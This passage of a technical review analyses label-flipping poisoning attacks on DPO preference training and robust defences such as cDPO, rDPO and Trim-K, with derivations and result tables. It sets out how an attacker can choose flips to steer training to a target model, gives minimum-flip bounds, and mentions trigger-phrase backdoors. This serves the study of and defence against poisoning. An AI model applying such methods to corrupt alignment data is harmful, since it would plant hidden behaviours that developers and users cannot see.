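These flips are concentrated, as deliberately placed flips can be, but they follow the kind of rule that FA-DPO fits. The match was imperfect in this test because the noise model used only the length features. An attacker who chose pairs without regard to length would leave that model little to learn from. The theory has a related weakness, since one theorem assumes correct flip rates to show that training finds the right preferences, and another assumes correct preferences to show that the estimated rates converge.

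### Why flips are easy to plan

For a log-linear policy, the gradient of the DPO loss is −β(1 − u)·v on a correctly labeled pair and βu·v on the same pair after a flip. The difference is

βu·v + β(1 − u)·v = βv

The probability u cancels, so a flip shifts the gradient by the same vector whatever the model's parameters are. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* builds on this fact.

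An attack on log-linear DPO therefore needs no simplified model of training, unlike the graph attacks. The attacker can choose a target model, then calculate the gradient g of the clean objective there. If the shifts from the chosen flips add up to −g, the poisoned gradient is zero at the target. With a penalty on distance from the reference, the objective has a single minimum, so training ends at the target. If the sum misses −g by a distance r, training ends within r/m of the target, where m measures how sharply the objective curves.

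The attacker therefore has to find a subset of fixed vectors with a given sum. Finding the smallest such subset is still NP-hard in general, and for some targets no subset works. But approximate methods exist, and the attacker can check a candidate subset by adding its vectors instead of training a model.

The same argument gives a minimum number of flips. If no feature vector is longer than 1, no shift is longer than 2β, so

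number of flips ≥ (‖g‖ − r)/(2β)

Here g is a sum over all pairs, so the bound grows with the dataset. If the gradient at the target averages 0.1β per pair, the attacker must flip at least 5% of the pairs. The true minimum can be much higher, because the bound assumes that every shift has the maximum length and points in exactly the right direction.

In the formula, a small β reduces the effect of each flip, but most of this protection cancels out because g, apart from the penalty term, is also proportional to β.

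*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* examines how few flips an attacker needs to reproduce the effect of an existing set of flips. With fixed features, two sets of flips whose shifts have the same sum produce the same model. If there are more pairs than features, many different sets have nearly the same sum, and an attacker can look for the smallest. This search is a linear program when the attacker can change label probabilities continuously.

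Let d list the label changes in the original attack, one entry per pair, and let Pd be the part of d that affects training. (P is the projection onto the row space of the matrix whose columns are the difference vectors.) Any equivalent attack costs at least

‖Pd‖² / (largest entry of Pd in absolute value)

This follows because every equivalent list of changes has the same projection Pd, so its product with Pd is always ‖Pd‖². The minimum-cost attack never costs more than the original. Adding features never lowers the minimum cost, because it leaves fewer equivalent sets of flips. On synthetic data, the minimum cost fell below the original attack's cost once there were about five times as many pairs as features.

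Tests with real language models started from an attack that flipped 5% of the labels to make answers longer. On a dataset of about 161,000 pairs, the method used 20% to 30% fewer flips than the original attack, though answers lengthened less. It used 8% to 13% fewer on about 74,000 pairs, and didn't reduce the number on 3,820 pairs. DPO trained the entire model in these tests, so the reduction doesn't depend strictly on fixed features.

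When all of a language model's parameters are being trained, the shift is β times the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, and it changes as the model learns. An attacker still benefits from choosing which pairs to flip. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, trained three models of about 7 billion parameters on 42,537 pairs about harmlessness. In one of them, flipping 25% of the pairs, chosen with the help of a model trained on the clean data, did about as much harm as flipping 50% at random.

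The paper's better-known figure of 0.5% is for a stronger attacker, who also adds a trigger phrase to the prompts. In those backdoor tests, a smaller β made the model easier to poison. Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that the most damaging pairs differ between models. The Llama model shared almost none with the other two, so an annotator who doesn't know which model the developer will train may choose less damaging pairs.

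Discarding the 10% of the data with the highest loss missed most of the poisoned pairs, while discarding the 10% with the lowest loss removed about 60% of the poisoned pairs that the attacker had selected by the clean model's confidence. BadLabel produced a similar reversal in image data.

### How each loss changes the effect of a flip

The other losses change the shift βv. For any loss ℓ(z), a flip moves the gradient by −[ℓ′(z) + ℓ′(−z)]·βv, and inserting the formulas gives these factors in front of βv:

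- DPO: 1
- cDPO: 1 − 2ε
- rDPO: 1/(1 − 2ε)
- sigmoid loss: 2u(1 − u)

For cDPO and rDPO the shift is still constant, so an attacker who knows ε can plan as easily as against DPO. With the sigmoid loss, the shift shrinks once the model is confident about a pair in either direction. Symmetry alone doesn't cause this, because the unhinged loss is also symmetric and its shift is always 2βv.

A smaller shift does not by itself make a method safer, because the loss also rescales correctly labeled pairs. In the table, ε is 30% and the model gives the truly better answer a probability of 0.5 or 0.9. The last two columns split the shift at a probability of 0.9 into the pull of a correctly labeled pair towards the better answer and the opposite pull of its flipped copy.

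| Loss | Shift at 0.5 | Shift at 0.9 | Correct pair's pull at 0.9 | Flipped pair's pull at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| cDPO | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| rDPO | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.85 | 1.65 |
| Sigmoid loss | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| FA-DPO, ε_x fixed at 30% | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

rDPO has the largest shift, but under it a flipped pair pulls only about twice as hard as a correct one, compared with nine times under DPO. (The negative entry for cDPO means that it pushes even a correct pair back towards a probability of 0.7.) At 0.5, where DPO training starts, correct and flipped copies pull equally hard under every loss in the table. As in the ten-group example, the five losses would lead to the same predictions if the model could treat each group of similar pairs separately, so they differ only when pairs share parameters.

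### Trimming the pairs that could do most harm

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) use the constant shift for defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. The length of the shift, s = β‖v‖, is the same whether or not an attacker has flipped the pair, so a defender can calculate it from poisoned data. Their Trim-K method removes the K pairs with the largest s before training, without trying to find the flipped pairs. K is an upper limit on the number of flips.

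Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but down-weights the top K pairs ranked by s, giving the i-th a weight of exp(−(K + 1 − i)/τ). In the main experiments, K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, so the top-ranked pair has a weight of 0.09 and the 24,000th has a weight of 0.30.

For N pairs ordered so that s_1 is the largest, Yang and colleagues proved that the gradient under Trim-K differs from the gradient of DPO on all the clean data by at most

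clean bias + K·s_(K+1)/(N − K)

The first term is the error from discarding good data, and the second limits the effect of any flips that remain. The clean bias is at most

(s_1 + … + s_K + K·s_(K+1))/N

The bound for Soft-Trim-K has the same two parts, with weights in place of removal. Both bounds hold for any placement of up to K flips, even one chosen by an attacker who knows the defence. If training also stays in a bounded region where the objective has curvature at least μ, the trained parameters differ from the clean ones by at most the gradient bound divided by μ.

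These bounds don't show that trimming helps. Without any defence, K flips move the average gradient by at most (s_1 + … + s_K)/N, and the general limit for Trim-K is never smaller than this. If all pairs have the same s and K is 30% of the data, the limit is 0.3s for plain DPO and 1.03s for Trim-K. Trimming can have the better guarantee only on data where the clean bias is well below its general limit. According to the paper, the theorem doesn't rank methods, so the evidence for trimming has to come from the experiments.

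### How the robust versions fared

The main experiments used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit. A small frozen model turned each answer into 384 features, which were used to train a log-linear policy. In the attacks, 30% of the labels were wrong. The top-impact attack flipped the pairs with the largest s, and the targeted attack was designed to produce a model on the opposite side of the reference from the clean model.

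The table gives the KL divergence between each trained policy and the one that DPO learns from clean labels, measured over 100 candidate answers per prompt. Lower is better. The divergence doesn't measure answer quality, so a policy that ranks the answers well can still score badly if it is overconfident. "Penalty" means an added term that discourages moving away from the reference model.

| Method | Clean labels | Random flips | Top-impact flips | Targeted flips |
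|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
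| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

rDPO, which had the true flip rate, was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones, where it ended almost four times as far from the clean policy as DPO with no protection. Its formula suggests why. At ε = 30%, rDPO is DPO minus 0.75z, and the extra term pushes the parameters steadily along the average of the labeled difference vectors. The unhinged loss follows the same average, which random flips only shorten but placed flips can reverse. Nothing in the extra term limits how far the parameters then move. Under the targeted attack, rDPO and Dr. DPO ended at a distance of 54 to 58 from the clean parameters, further away than the attacker's own target, at 40.

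Dr. DPO gives less weight to pairs with a high loss. At the setting in these tests, its objective is −ln of the average u, so minimizing it is equivalent to minimizing the average of 1 − u, the sigmoid loss in SymPO. The Dr. DPO row is therefore the closest these results come to testing a bounded, symmetric loss against deliberately placed flips, and it did worse than plain DPO in both attacks. Yang and colleagues note that if the attacked pairs are the easy ones to fit, such weighting can favor the poisoned labels. It is puzzling that Dr. DPO ended almost exactly at the DPO policy with clean labels, because the sigmoid loss usually has its minimum elsewhere. Yang and colleagues did not test cDPO, SymPO itself or FA-DPO.

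WDPO and KLDPO are designed for shifts in the population of pairs rather than for wrong labels. They had the lowest distances under targeted flips, but their scores hardly vary between columns and are about as high with clean labels as with flipped ones. WDPO's objective includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so part of its stability probably comes from learning less from all labels, including correct ones.

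Trim-K is an exact fit for the top-impact attack and removed every flipped pair. The remaining distance of 0.018 came from losing 30% of the data. The targeted attack placed only 42% of its flips among the pairs that Trim-K removes, so trimming discarded many good pairs and did slightly worse than DPO. With the penalty, Trim-K reduced the distance from 0.289 to 0.118, but the penalty alone reduced it to 0.130. An attacker who knew about the trimming could put even fewer flips among the removed pairs, but the experiments did not test this.

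### Smaller budgets and other models

Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack at four budgets on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets: Stanford Human Preferences, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. They compared only DPO and their own methods. The distances below cover only the two answers in each test pair, so they can't be compared with those above.

| Dataset and budget | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
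|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Stanford, 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF, 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF, 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback, 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback, 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

With 5% of preferences flipped, a more plausible share for a few dishonest annotators, the penalty did more harm than the attack. With 30% flipped, the penalty helped a great deal, and trimming added little further benefit.

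The defender also has to choose K. With 20% of the labels flipped, the penalized methods beat DPO for every assumed budget from 0% to 32%. At an assumed budget of 0% they are DPO with a penalty, so their tolerance of a wrong K comes mostly from the penalty. Trim-K without the penalty generally got worse as K grew. Overestimating K also does harm when the labels are clean. With K at 30% of the larger dataset, the distance in that case was 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K.

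None of these experiments trained a full language model. The closest one trained a small neural network with eight hidden units on top of frozen features, using 6,000 pairs. In this network, the shift from a flip depends on the parameters, so the bounds no longer apply. Under a 30% targeted attack, the distance was 0.213 for DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K, 0.141 for DPO with the penalty and 0.115 for Trim-K with the penalty. Recalculating s every 500 steps reduced the distance for Trim-K with the penalty to 0.106.
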